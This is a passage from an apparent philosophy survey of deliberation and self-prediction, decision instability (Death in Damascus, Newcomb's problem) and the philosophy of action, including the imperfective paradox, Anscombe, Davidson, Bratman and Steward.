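Spohn also argued that act credences have no use in making a decision. The diner prefers white because it is worth 12 and red is worth 10. The probability that she will order white does not affect this comparison, so there seems no reason to include it in a description of how she decides. Levi similarly grants that a deliberator could assign probabilities to her options without contradicting herself, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" if she cannot use them to calculate the value of anything.

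A quantity may exist even if it is useless for making a decision. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott, who observes that people can prefer one event to another when neither depends on what they do, although on the usual theory these preferences play no part in their choices. For example, a diner can hope for a dry evening even if the weather makes no difference to which wine she should order.

Act credences may also have uses that Spohn's argument leaves out. According to Rabinowicz, someone who thinks she is unlikely to choose an option, and doesn't find it attractive at first sight, can save time by giving it less thought. Fernandes points out that predictions about an unfinished decision can help with other plans. If the diner thinks she will probably choose white wine, she might advise a friend to order the fish so that they can share a bottle. Some theories also treat deliberation as a process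 in which act credences change step by step. Spohn told Rabinowicz that these replies confuse decision theory with a theory of how people deliberate, and he thinks decision theory is entirely inadequate for that task. His argument is therefore limited to what belongs in a model of rational choice, and it doesn't settle what the diner may believe while she is deciding.

### Credences that vanish at seven o'clock

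Hájek's main complaint is that the strong thesis makes credences disappear for no good reason. Suppose that at noon the diner gives a probability of one half to ordering red that evening. The strong thesis allows this because she isn't deliberating yet. At seven she opens the wine list and her credence vanishes. A few minutes later she settles on red and it returns, now at or near 1. On the usual Bayesian view, people should revise their credences only in response to evidence, but at seven she has only begun to deliberate.

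The diner's credence at noon about which wine she will order also conflicts with a principle called Reflection, according to which a person's credence now should equal the credence she expects to have later. She expects to have no credence at seven, so by this principle she should have none at noon either.

Gaps in her credences would also spread to other matters. Hájek imagines that he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence he had about her worrying would also be his credence about going to Iraq, so he must have neither. A looser connection has the same effect. Rabinowicz gives the general formula for an event E that is more or less likely depending on whether the agent does A:

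P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)]

Suppose a man's wife has a 90 per cent chance of worrying if he goes to Iraq and a 10 per cent chance if he goes to Italy. If he thinks it 30 per cent likely that she will worry, he is committed to a credence of (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25, that he will go to Iraq. To avoid having a credence about his own choice, he must have none about whether she will worry. He also could not have one about what a twin will choose if he expects the twin to choose as he does, or about his dinner next Tuesday if he expects to choose the same meal as tonight. Spohn and Levi accept that the gaps spread this way. Their position is consistent, but it requires a deliberator to give up many opinions that seem harmless.

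In another of Hájek's cases, someone knows a great deal about two people who each face a decision. She knows that she is one of them, but not which one. If she forms credences about what both will do, one of those credences will be about herself. She has no reason to form a credence about one person rather than the other, so she would have to form none about either. Even if she were 99.9 per cent sure which person she was, she could be certain of obeying the strong thesis only by having no credences about either.

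Hájek adds that a deliberator usually has better evidence about her choice than other people do. The diner remembers what she ordered on other evenings, and she may notice that she leans slightly towards red when nobody else can tell. It would be odd if her friends could predict her order but she could not.

### Two ways of answering the question

Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps like these are common whenever someone takes time to revise her beliefs. They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer. At lunch she learns something important, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent confident, but she has no new figure yet. Her credence that the butler will strike again is equally unsettled. If deliberation is also a way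 of revising one's beliefs, the diner's missing credence is no more mysterious than Marple's.

The comparison helps explain how the gaps spread, but not how the diner's gap begins. Marple has new evidence to think about, while the diner has only opened a wine list. The comparison also makes the gap depend on how long thinking takes, so a fast enough reasoner would hardly have one. Liu and Price acknowledge both points and turn to Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge for a stronger explanation.

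A person asked whether she believes it is raining normally looks out of the window. She does not search her mind for signs of the belief, though she might do so to find out what she believed yesterday. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the question about the weather. Moran distinguishes a theoretical way of learning about one's mind, which relies on evidence about oneself, from a deliberative way, in which one learns what one thinks by making up one's mind.

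He applies the distinction to action too. To answer the question "What will I order?", the diner thinks about the taste of the wine and what she is going to eat, and she knows the answer once she has decided. Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner can sensibly ask whether he wants toast this morning and whether he expects to want it tomorrow. But if she asks both whether he wants toast this morning and whether he expects to order it, the second question seems only to repeat the first.

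On this account, Hájek is right that the diner is in a better position than her friends to know what she will order, because she can settle the matter by deciding. While deciding, she sets aside the kind of evidence her friends rely on, so her earlier credence lapses even though she has no new evidence. Similarly, someone who discovers that she is one of the two people in Hájek's example gains a new way of finding out what that person will do, and her old prediction loses its former standing.

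Transparency explains why a forecast would not answer the diner's question, but it is less clear that it prevents her from having one. Rabinowicz reports Howard Sobel's remark that a deliberator who was interrupted and asked what he was likely to do would often find that he already had an opinion. It would be strange to claim that the interruption had created the opinion.

Liu and Price accept that a record of the old credence may remain, and that a phone in the diner's pocket might predict her order while she is choosing. They doubt that either should count as her credence, since the record no longer guides her and the phone is not responsible for what she decides. Hájek reports that Price has also described act credences as "muted", meaning that they exist during deliberation but don't play their usual role. Hájek regards this, with some justification, as a retreat from the strong thesis.

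In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes a position between the two sides, using an example from Marušić. Someone who has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions is deciding whether to train for a marathon. It is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run if she believes her record, but she seems irrational if she ignores it. Vavova compares her with a reliable athlete who has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but only the first runner's obstacle, keeping up the training, is up to her. If she thought of giving up as bad luck, she would be mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake might cause her to fail.

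According to Vavova, the runner can still take her record into account. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange for support and avoid starting her attempt in a stressful month. So deliberation changes how an agent should use a prediction about herself, but it doesn't make the prediction impossible or irrational. This view is more plausible than the strong thesis for difficult, drawn-out decisions, in which the agent has to plan around her own weaknesses. It is a weaker objection to Liu and Price in the wine case, because the diner has nothing to carry out after she orders. The runner's 30 per cent is mainly a prediction about whether she will keep her resolution, and even defenders of the strong thesis accept that people can predict their later choices.

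### Decisions as beliefs that make themselves true

If a decision is a belief that makes itself true, as Velleman holds, then deliberation is a way of arriving at a prediction. He explains how such a belief could work by supposing that people have a standing desire to know what they are doing. This desire gives Tamsin, who is choosing between going to bed and staying up with her book, an extra motive to do whichever she expects to do. When her other motives are fairly evenly balanced, expecting to do one of them may be enough to make her do it. Her belief counts as a decision if she also knows that it will make itself true in this way.

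Velleman calls Tamsin's licence to believe either thing, whatever her other evidence indicates, "epistemic freedom". To explain it, he adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, which Fernandes recounts. A doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient wherever the doctor predicts. The doctor may have conclusive evidence about where the patient will go, perhaps including evidence about what he is about to predict. But he also knows that a different prediction would have come true if he had made it. Velleman infers that the doctor is entitled to contradict what his evidence as a whole proves, and therefore that epistemic freedom does not require ignorance.

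James Joyce and Jenann Ismael alter Velleman's account so that the belief is about the decision. When Tamsin comes to believe that she has decided to go to bed, her belief is the decision, whereas in Velleman's account her belief causes the action that makes it true. Joyce and Ismael compare such beliefs to promises. A person makes a promise by saying "I promise", and needs no earlier evidence that she was going to make one. This version does not require a desire to know what one is doing, but something must still lead from the decision to the action. Joyce requires the agent to believe that her decision will cause her to act.

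Fernandes objects that these accounts give people epistemic freedom over ordinary beliefs they form in response to evidence. Suppose an insomniac knows that he will lie awake if he expects to, and that he will sleep if he expects to. Either belief would come true, so he is epistemically free by Velleman's definition. Yet he bases his expectation on what happened on other nights, and it does not feel like a decision. Velleman could reply that the insomniac's belief is not a decision because it works through anxiety rather than through a desire to know what he is doing. But then epistemic freedom alone does not explain why people feel free when they decide.

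Her other objection concerns justification. Once Tamsin believes that she will stay up, and knows that this belief will make itself true, she has good evidence for it. But she doesn't have that evidence before she forms the belief, so at most the belief is justified once she has formed it, which doesn't show that she was justified in forming it. The child who expects a toy bear for Christmas is in the same position. Fernandes thinks that Velleman, Joyce and Ismael all leave unexplained why Tamsin seems able to believe either thing at will, though they rely on it. If one assumes that ability from the start, one can explain more simply why she feels free, without appealing to epistemic freedom.

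Fernandes thinks ignorance accounts, which trace Tamsin's apparent freedom partly to her not knowing what she will decide, are more promising. They do not identify decisions with beliefs, so they need no special rule allowing people to believe things without evidence. Fernandes rejects the strong thesis, since her version requires only that Tamsin regard both options as serious possibilities, even if Tamsin thinks one is more likely. Fernandes does not claim to have defended this account fully. Ignorance can be only part of the explanation, because Tamsin may also not know what her friend will order, yet she does not feel free to decide it.

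### Where Joyce and Levi disagree

Joyce presents himself as an opponent of Levi, saying that deliberation "mandates" prediction because an agent's beliefs about her own decisions help cause her actions. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) argues that Joyce and Levi largely agree. Joyce holds that a deliberator may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do, a claim he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. He also thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". A supporter of the strong thesis could accept both claims.

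According to Liu and Price, the two sides differ mainly in what they call a belief. Ramsey kept beliefs and intentions apart. For him, an agent makes it true that she will now take a given option, rather than discovering it. She forms an intention, and only then acquires a belief about what she will do. Joyce thinks that the intention already contains a belief. As the diner comes to favour red, Ramsey would describe her as closer to an intention, and Joyce would describe her as more confident that she will decide on red. When Levi denies that she can predict her choice, he means a prediction from ordinary evidence, and Joyce does not think that her decision rests on such a prediction.

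This is convincing but limited. If everyone agrees on what a half-formed intention does, whether to call it a credence is a choice of words. The same is true of whether a forecast on the diner's phone belongs to her, and of whether "deliberation" means the whole evening's indecision or the moment she makes up her mind. If it means the whole evening, she can provisionally choose red, form a credence on that basis and then think again. Liu and Price can accept this credence because she arrived at it by deciding.

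Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used these words the same way. Joyce says that a deliberator *need not* match her beliefs about her action to the evidence she already has. Liu and Price find this too weak, because they think she has given up the theoretical way of answering the question of what she will do and cannot return to it without ceasing to deliberate. Hájek and Vavova think she can keep an ordinary forecast in mind while she decides. Whether she can is partly a question about what human minds can do. If the diner can remember that she nearly always orders red, believe that she probably will tonight, and still compare the two wines on their merits, the strong thesis is false as a description of her.

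The accounts also disagree about certainty. Suppose someone shows the diner conclusive evidence that she will order red, and she believes it. On an ignorance account, she can no longer deliberate, because white has stopped being a serious possibility for her. On Velleman's account, she is still free to believe that she will order white, since if she came to believe it she would be right. The ignorance account describes this case better. If she seriously considers white, she must doubt that the evidence was conclusive, and if she has no doubt, it is hard to see what she could be trying to settle. Levi goes further and says that white is no longer available to her. But as Hájek points out, people can often do things they are certain they won't do. The waiter would still bring her white if she asked.

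## Fleeing Death when each plan argues against itself

Spohn thought that the probability of one's own act has no use in deciding whether to perform it. But it seems useful in some problems, where leaning towards an option gives a person evidence about how that option would turn out. The best-known example is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which adapts a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

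Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death follows an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier, and a person dies if and only if he is in the city the book lists for him. If the man expects to stay in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. Once he expects to go to Aleppo, the same reasoning makes Damascus look safer. Philosophers call this decision instability. The book's entry is already settled and he cannot change it, but it is unsettled for him, and his best evidence about it is his own inclination.

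### The value of staying and the value of going

Evidential decision theory values an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory takes the same average but weights each outcome by the probability of the circumstances that would produce it, which the agent cannot influence. If D is the value of an outcome and S stands for each possible state of the world, the formulas are:

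Evidential value of A = sum of D(S and A) × P(S given A)

Causal value of A = sum of D(S and A) × P(S)

In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) puts a woman named Tereza in the man's position. Survival is worth 10 to her, death is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1 from either value.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

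Suppose Death's book is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city she chooses. The evidential value of staying is 0.1 and that of going is −0.9. She will almost certainly die either way, so she should stay and save the fare.

The causal values depend on how likely she thinks Death is to be in Aleppo, which depends on how likely she thinks she is to go there. For simplicity, suppose she trusts the book completely. If her current probability of travelling is q, her probability that Death will be in Aleppo is also q. Staying is then worth 10q, and going is worth 10(1 − q) − 1, or 9 − 10q.

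- At q = 0.2, staying is worth 2 and going is worth 7.
- At q = 0.8, staying is worth 8 and going is worth 1.
- At q = 0.45, each is worth 4.5.

Whether she thinks she will probably stay or probably go, she has reason to do the opposite. The two options are equally good only when her probability of going is 0.45. This is slightly below one half because the fare makes going worthwhile only if Death is somewhat more likely than not to be in Damascus. Khan puts this probability at 0.474, but these payoffs give 0.45, or about 0.449 if the book is right 99 per cent of the time.

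### Deliberation that uses its own progress

In the 1980s Brian Skyrms developed a model of how someone like Tereza might reason. She starts with some probability q of travelling, uses it to work out where Death is likely to be, and calculates the value of each option. She then becomes more confident that she will take the option that looks better, and calculates again. The model requires act credences, which Levi and Spohn would not allow her. In a simple version, q changes in proportion to the difference between the two causal values, which is 9 − 20q. If she starts at 0.2 and adds 0.02 to q for each unit of difference, she moves to 0.3, then 0.36, then 0.396, and gradually approaches 0.45.

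Tereza's half-finished reasoning affects the values she is comparing, whereas the hiker could stop halfway through adding up distances on his map without making either path longer. Her reasoning can have this effect even if her choice is not metaphysically open. Her starting probability and the rule for revising it fix every later figure, so a deterministic machine could go through the same steps.

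Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem (2007) shows why it matters which stage of an agent's reasoning we look at. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. A hit would be worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to attempt murder and also likely to miss. In Joyce's (2009) version, Mary starts out 28 per cent likely to shoot. The probability that she has the lesion is 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she does not, which makes it 0.3 overall. Shooting is then worth 10 − (20 × 0.3), or 4, so it seems that she should shoot according to causal decision theory. Egan thinks shooting is plainly irrational, because most people who shoot in her situation miss.

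In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) replies that Egan is applying advice suited to Mary's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed. When she notices that she favours shooting, she should become more confident that she has the lesion. If she were certain that she would shoot, the probability of the lesion would be 0.75 and shooting would be worth −5. But if she then leaned towards not shooting, the lesion would become less likely and shooting would look better again. With Joyce's figures, the two options are equally good when she is 60 per cent likely to shoot. Armendt suggests that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after the first step of this reasoning.

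On Armendt's view, causal decision theory gives Mary correct advice at every stage, relative to what she believes then. Joyce is stricter and holds that, before she acts, Mary should use all the relevant information she can get without giving anything up. Her deliberation keeps supplying more of it until she reaches a balance, so only her assessment at the balance should guide her.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He concludes that she must always be at the balance, and regards the step-by-step model as a "crutch" for seeing that a balance exists. If he is right, Tereza doesn't need to pass through 0.3 and 0.36, since she could find the answer by solving 10q = 9 − 10q. She must still be uncertain about what she will do, because the solution is itself a state of uncertainty. The intermediate steps matter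 more for Joyce, who treats them as a source of evidence, and for Armendt, who allows Tereza to act on them.

### Eells's metatickle

Evidential decision theorists have also appealed to what an agent learns by deliberating, mainly to deal with Newcomb's problem. Tomas can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted he would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted he would take both. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is 90 per cent likely to be there if Tomas takes one box and 10 per cent likely if he takes both. The evidential value of taking one box is $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. According to causal decision theory, he should take both, because his choice cannot affect what is in the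 opaque box, and taking both gets him an extra $1,000 whatever it contains.

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated evidential decision theorist would take both boxes too. The predictor must have relied on something about Tomas that also influences his choice. Eells assumed that it could influence a rational person's choice only through his beliefs and desires. Once Tomas knows what he believes and wants, his choice tells him nothing further about what the predictor saw, so it gives him no further evidence about the box. In the usual terminology, this self-knowledge "screens off" his act as evidence. If T is a full description of his beliefs and desires, then:

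P(million given T and his act) = P(million given T)

Philosophers call T a metatickle, after an imaginary case in which Tomas feels a tickle exactly when the million is in the box. The tickle would give him all the evidence about the box that his choice could. If T does the same, the evidential and causal formulas give the same result, and he takes both boxes.

Huttegger thinks the main gap in this argument is that Eells did not make clear how a deliberator acquires this knowledge. Skyrms had already tried to model this. In his model, Tomas's choice stops being evidence about the money only as he becomes certain what he will choose. The evidence favours taking one box as long as the million is more than 0.1 percentage points more likely given that choice, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 he would give up. While he is undecided, the difference is much larger, so he leans towards one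 box. As he grows more certain, the difference shrinks until the options are equally good. He stops there, nearly sure that he will take one box but still with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". He ends up certain of taking both only if he starts out close to that decision.

Eells responded by adding an urge to reach a decision, which would push Tomas out of this state. Huttegger objects that whether someone hurries or procrastinates is not part of evidential decision theory. He proposes instead that the difference between the two probabilities keeps shrinking for as long as Tomas thinks, however certain he is about his choice. When the options become equally good, his choice is still some evidence about the money, so he may have more to learn and no reason to stop. The difference then falls below 0.001, and taking both boxes becomes the better option. Tomas may lean towards one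 box for a while, but wherever he started, he ends up certain that he will take both.

David Lewis objected that Eells's defence works only for fully rational people who know their own minds, whereas partly rational people also need advice. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that anyone who follows a decision theory needs access to the beliefs and desires it uses. But he concedes that the difference need not disappear if Tomas thinks the predictor knows more about how he makes decisions than he can find out himself. Tomas would then believe that hidden factors affect his choice, so he would not act with what Huttegger calls integrity. This concession is substantial, because the usual story gives no reason to think that Tomas can learn as much about himself as the predictor did.

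### When Tereza learns what she wants

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she goes. The evidential value of staying is 10x and that of going is 9 − 10y. Her probability of travelling appears in neither value. The options are equally good when x + y = 0.9, and she should stay if the sum is higher and go if it is lower.

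As she deliberates, x and y move towards each other. Khan assumes that they take the shortest path, so that x rises by as much as y falls and they meet at their average. Khan finds this plausible because both initial figures reflect Death's reliability, and there seems no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum never changes on this path, so Tereza's starting beliefs completely determine what she will do:

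| Starting x and y | Where they meet | Final value of staying | Final value of going | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.50 | 5 | 4 | She stays |
| 0.01 and 0.89 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Her probability of travelling never changes |
| 0.01 and 0.79 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 | She goes |

Tereza could therefore finish with the causal deliberator's probability of 0.45 only if x and y added up to exactly 0.9 and she had started at 0.45. Khan concludes that, on this assumption, the model does not reconcile the two theories in Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the options are equally good when the *difference* between the two probabilities reaches a certain size. Any process that removes the difference will eventually make taking both boxes the better option, whatever path it follows.

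Deliberation also does very little on Khan's shortest path. The value of staying minus the value of going is 10(x + y) − 9, which is constant along the path. If Tereza starts with 0.01 and 0.99, staying is better by 1 both before she thinks about her inclinations and after she has finished. She becomes more optimistic about surviving, but nothing she learns affects her choice.

On other paths deliberation can change the result, but the result depends on which path she takes. Suppose she again starts with x at 0.01 and y at 0.99. If she raises x to match y, she ends up almost certain that Death is in Aleppo, and stays. If she lowers y to match x, she ends up almost certain that Death is in Damascus, and goes. To finish at the causal balance, she would have to leave the shortest path and arrive at the balance at exactly the right moment, with exactly the right probability of travelling. Khan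 regards such a reconciliation as forced, and it is hard to see why a rational person's thoughts would be so well timed.

### Leaving Damascus undecided

Causal deliberation has its own problem, because it leaves Tereza 45 per cent likely to travel when she must either travel or stay. Arntzenius says that acting in this state means performing a mixed act, with a 45 per cent chance of going and a 55 per cent chance of staying. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases this proposal relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's view. Joyce and Armendt treat the balance as a tie. Both options are worth 4.5, so Tereza may pick either.

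Picking settles what she does, but it also upsets the balance. If she picks Aleppo and then thinks about it, she will expect Death to be there and wish she had stayed. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a decision. Joyce and Armendt do not, and Armendt observes that either choice would be open to regret. Their view seems better, because a rule against foreseeable regret would forbid both of the things she can actually do. But it means she has to stop deliberating when she picks, or her reasons will change again.

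Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a case in which Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister will kill Tereza immediately if she reaches the balance and so ends up unsure what she will do. If she commits to either city, she has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, so it seems she should commit, although she would then have reason to prefer the other city. A supporter of Joyce's view could reply that the requirement to use free information does not apply here, because further deliberation is not free. That reply explains why she may stop deliberating early, but she still needs some way of choosing a city and sticking to it.

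A more basic criticism is that the balance misrepresents what Tereza can expect. If she trusts the book completely, she knows that Death will find her whichever city she picks, yet at the balance she values each option at 4.5. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares this to believing that Death can predict everything about her except her final decision. The paper defends a theory on which she should accept that Death will be wherever she goes, and save the cost of the journey. A causal decision theorist can answer that the book is already written and that 4.5 measures what each journey would achieve given her uncertainty about the entry, not how her day will end.

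That answer is harder to accept if she can pay to let a coin decide. Arif Ahmed raised this difficulty in 2014 with a case in which Death cannot predict how the coin will land. A fair coin would save Tereza half the time and send her to Aleppo half the time, so with Khan's payoffs, using it would be worth 4.5 minus the fee. If she picks a city herself, she can expect 0 or −1. But by causal decision theory, either city is worth 4.5 at the balance, so she should pay nothing for the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes Ahmed's objection to show that causal decision theorists consider too few of the ways in which outcomes can depend on a choice. Causal decision theorists can reply that paying for a coin does not move Death. Even so, Tereza knows that people who use the coin often survive and people who pick for themselves do not, and it is hard to see why she should ignore this.

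The way she revises her probabilities could also affect the result. If q starts at 0.2 and she changes it by 0.08 for each unit of difference in value, it moves to 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.504, overshooting the balance by less each time. If she changes it by 0.1 instead, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.2 forever. Armendt notes that this oscillation occurs only when people revise in separate steps. In Death in Damascus, continuous revision towards the better option always reaches the balance, and stepwise revision will too if the steps shrink suitably over time. This is a good reply for the causal version, because the payoffs fix the balance and the method of revision affects only whether and how she gets there. It does not help the evidential version, in which different paths lead to different cities. Problems with more than two options may also have no stable balance.

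Finally, the last camel may leave before Tereza has finished deliberating. Armendt thinks she should then take whichever option looks better at that moment. If she has reached 0.36, going is worth 5.4 and staying 3.6, so she should go. One step later, at 0.504, she should stay. Skyrms similarly regarded an agent's current values as her best estimate of the values she will have when she must act. But if Tereza can see that her next step would reverse her preference, her current preference is a poor guide. Armendt's more useful practical advice is that someone who recognises that her reasoning is heading for a tie can just pick, without working through the remaining steps or finding the exact balance.

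## Crossing a road and being able to stop

Tereza struggled to decide before the last camel left. Once someone has decided and begun to act, part of her action is still in the future, and she may be able to stop. Suppose Ines is halfway across a road on her way to a bakery. She is crossing the road, and that would still be true if she were about to turn back or a cyclist were about to knock her over, although it would then never be true that she crossed it.

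Linguists call the form "is crossing" imperfective because it presents an action as under way. The perfective "crossed" presents it as a completed whole. With some verbs the difference hardly matters, since anyone who was walking at noon has walked. But crossing a road has an end point, and Ines can be crossing without ever reaching the other side. It is therefore unclear how a sentence about the present can be about a crossing when there may never be one. David Dowty, who worked on this puzzle in the 1970s, called it the imperfective paradox.

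Dowty proposed that Ines is crossing if she reaches the other side in every continuation of the present in which events go normally. A continuation with a reckless cyclist is not normal, so it is excluded. But what counts as normal has to depend on more than her intentions. In an example from Fred Landman, a good swimmer who sets off from one side of the Atlantic intending to reach the other is not swimming across it.

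These continuations need not be metaphysically open. A clockwork toy can be crossing a table even though a marble already rolling towards it is certain to knock it over. Ines's crossing is open in that it is unfinished, but this does not show that the past has left undecided whether she will arrive.

### The steps Ines has not taken

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe treats an action as intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Her main example is a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into a house's water tank. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. He is pumping because he is filling the tank, and he is filling the tank because he is poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe holds that this is one action with four descriptions, each wider than the one before. The widest, that he is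 poisoning the people, is already true although nobody has drunk the water.

At some point the answers no longer take this form. The man may hope that the deaths will bring better people to power, but it would be odd to say that he is already bringing them to power. Anscombe observed that the less we can take a result for granted, the more natural it is to say that someone is acting "in order to" achieve it. Ines is crossing the road and going to the bakery, but we would hardly say that she is already making sandwiches for tomorrow's picnic.

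Michael Thompson developed this approach in *Life and Action* (2008). If someone asks Ines why she is stepping off the kerb, she can answer, "I'm crossing the road". Thompson calls this a naive explanation and contrasts it with a sophisticated one, such as "because I want to cross the road". The naive explanation explains part of the action by citing the whole, and Thompson thinks it is more basic. He suggests that wanting or intending to cross is like the crossing itself, something begun but not yet complete, rather than a separate thing behind the movement.

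He supports this by dividing an action into parts. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone from one end of a path to the other. She also intentionally pushes it along the first half, because she is pushing it to the end, and the same is true of the first quarter. Thompson concludes that any such action has parts that the agent performs because she is performing the whole. A critic can object that Ines has no intention about the third of her fifteen steps. Thompson can reply that she would have an answer if someone asked why she took it. That reply is weaker for the first few millimetres of a step, where the question barely makes sense, so the division probably cannot go on forever.

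Donald Davidson defended the rival view in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He held that an action is an event, and that an agent acts for a reason when a suitable desire and belief cause that event. On this view, Ines's desire for bread and her belief that crossing will get her to the bakery together cause her to cross.

Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". Suppose Ines has a second reason to cross, which is to avoid a neighbour coming along the pavement. She could have both reasons and still cross only because of the bread. Davidson saw no good explanation for this difference except that one reason caused her to cross and the other did not.

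On this theory, the steps Ines has not taken affect what she does only through her thoughts about them. Her desire and belief exist now, whether or not she gets to the other side. The theory therefore avoids a difficulty that Thompson faces, since he seems to explain steps she has already taken by a crossing that may never exist. He can answer that he explains them by the crossing under way, which does exist. But then he has to say what makes her first seven steps part of a crossing and not a walk to the traffic island, and the obvious answer is that she means to go all the way across.

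Davidson's theory has its own difficulty, which he pointed out in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises that he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement and would have been a reason for it, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify how reasons must cause a movement for it to be an intentional action.

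Later causal theorists have often added that an intention must keep guiding the movement while it happens. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that this guidance is what makes a movement an action, whatever caused it beforehand. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the brake or the wheel because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene.

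Once causal theorists accept this, they disagree less with Thompson. Both hold that something must last throughout the crossing and connect each step with those still to come. Causal theorists take it to be a mental state that causes and guides the movement, while Thompson takes it to be the action itself in progress. Neither account requires an undetermined future. Anscombe argued in 1971 that physical determinism would make freedom an illusion, but her argument depended on a separate view of causation, not on the fact that actions take time.

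### What an intention leaves open

Ines stops thinking about whether to cross, though she may still want a coffee from the café on her own side of the road. Her desires and beliefs alone do not explain this. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that an intention is a state distinct from desires and beliefs that commits a person to a plan, and that people need intentions because they have too little time to compare every option at every moment.

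In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (2013) attribute to Bratman the view that earlier intentions pose new problems for later deliberation and rule out options that conflict with them. Once Ines intends to cross, she has to work out whether to let a van go first, and she no longer considers the café. Her intention leaves details open, such as how fast she walks and where she steps onto the far pavement. It also needs to be stable enough that she doesn't get stuck in the road reconsidering at every step, but flexible enough that she can stop for the van.

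Rao and Georgeff turn this into a formal model for designing artificial agents. They represent each possible world as a tree with a single past and a branching future. The model separates an agent's uncertainty about what the world is like, which it represents with several trees, from the actions she can choose, which it represents as branches within each tree.

Their example is Phil, an American politician who can defend his seat in the House of Representatives, run for the Senate or retire. He is sure to keep his House seat if he defends it, and that is worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100. If he maximises expected value, he should run when he thinks his chance of winning is above one half. The trees that represent his beliefs include a branch for retirement, but the trees that represent his goals leave it out because he does not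 take it seriously. When he decides, the trees that represent his intentions keep only the branches he has chosen.

Removing a branch in this way does not make the action impossible. Phil still believes that he could retire, and Ines could still turn back. Her crossing is settled from her point of view, though perhaps not in fact. The model also does not require any branch to be metaphysically open, since Phil only has to believe that the choice is available.

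### Settling matters by acting

Steward thinks an agent needs more than this. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that an agent settles certain matters when she acts, such as whether her leg moves forward. Ines's earlier decision to cross did not settle whether her leg would move, because she could have changed her mind until she moved. But if determinism is true, the past settled it before she was born, and nobody can settle what is already settled. Steward concludes that if there are any agents, determinism is false.

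Most libertarians claim that determinism would rule out free or responsible action, but Steward claims that it would rule out all action, including that of many animals. The alternative she requires is fairly modest. Ines must have the power to refrain from this movement at this moment, but she does not need another attractive option.

Compatibilists can reply that "settle" can mean either fixing something that the past and the laws of nature had left open or making the difference to how something turns out. A referee who has seen the ball cross the line may be certain to award the goal, but she still settles whether it counts, because the score would have been different if she had ruled the other way. Similarly, Ines settles whether she crosses, because she would have stopped if she had chosen to.

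Steward denies that this kind of dependence is enough. On Steward's view, if each state of Ines's brain inevitably produces the next, Ines does nothing herself and is merely the place where these events happen. A compatibilist can answer that the events include her noticing the van, judging that she has time and adjusting her pace, and that doing something consists of events like these.

Indeterminism also has a drawback. If Ines could either go on or stop given exactly the same past, then nothing about her beforehand explains which she does, and critics of libertarianism say that the outcome is a matter of luck. Steward can answer that the outcome is up to Ines because she has a basic power to control her movements. But a compatibilist also believes that she has this power, and will want a further reason to think that she can exercise it only if the past has left the matter undecided. The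 ordinary meaning of "settle" does not provide that reason, because the referee also settles, in that sense, whether the goal counts.

### Seeing to it that something happens

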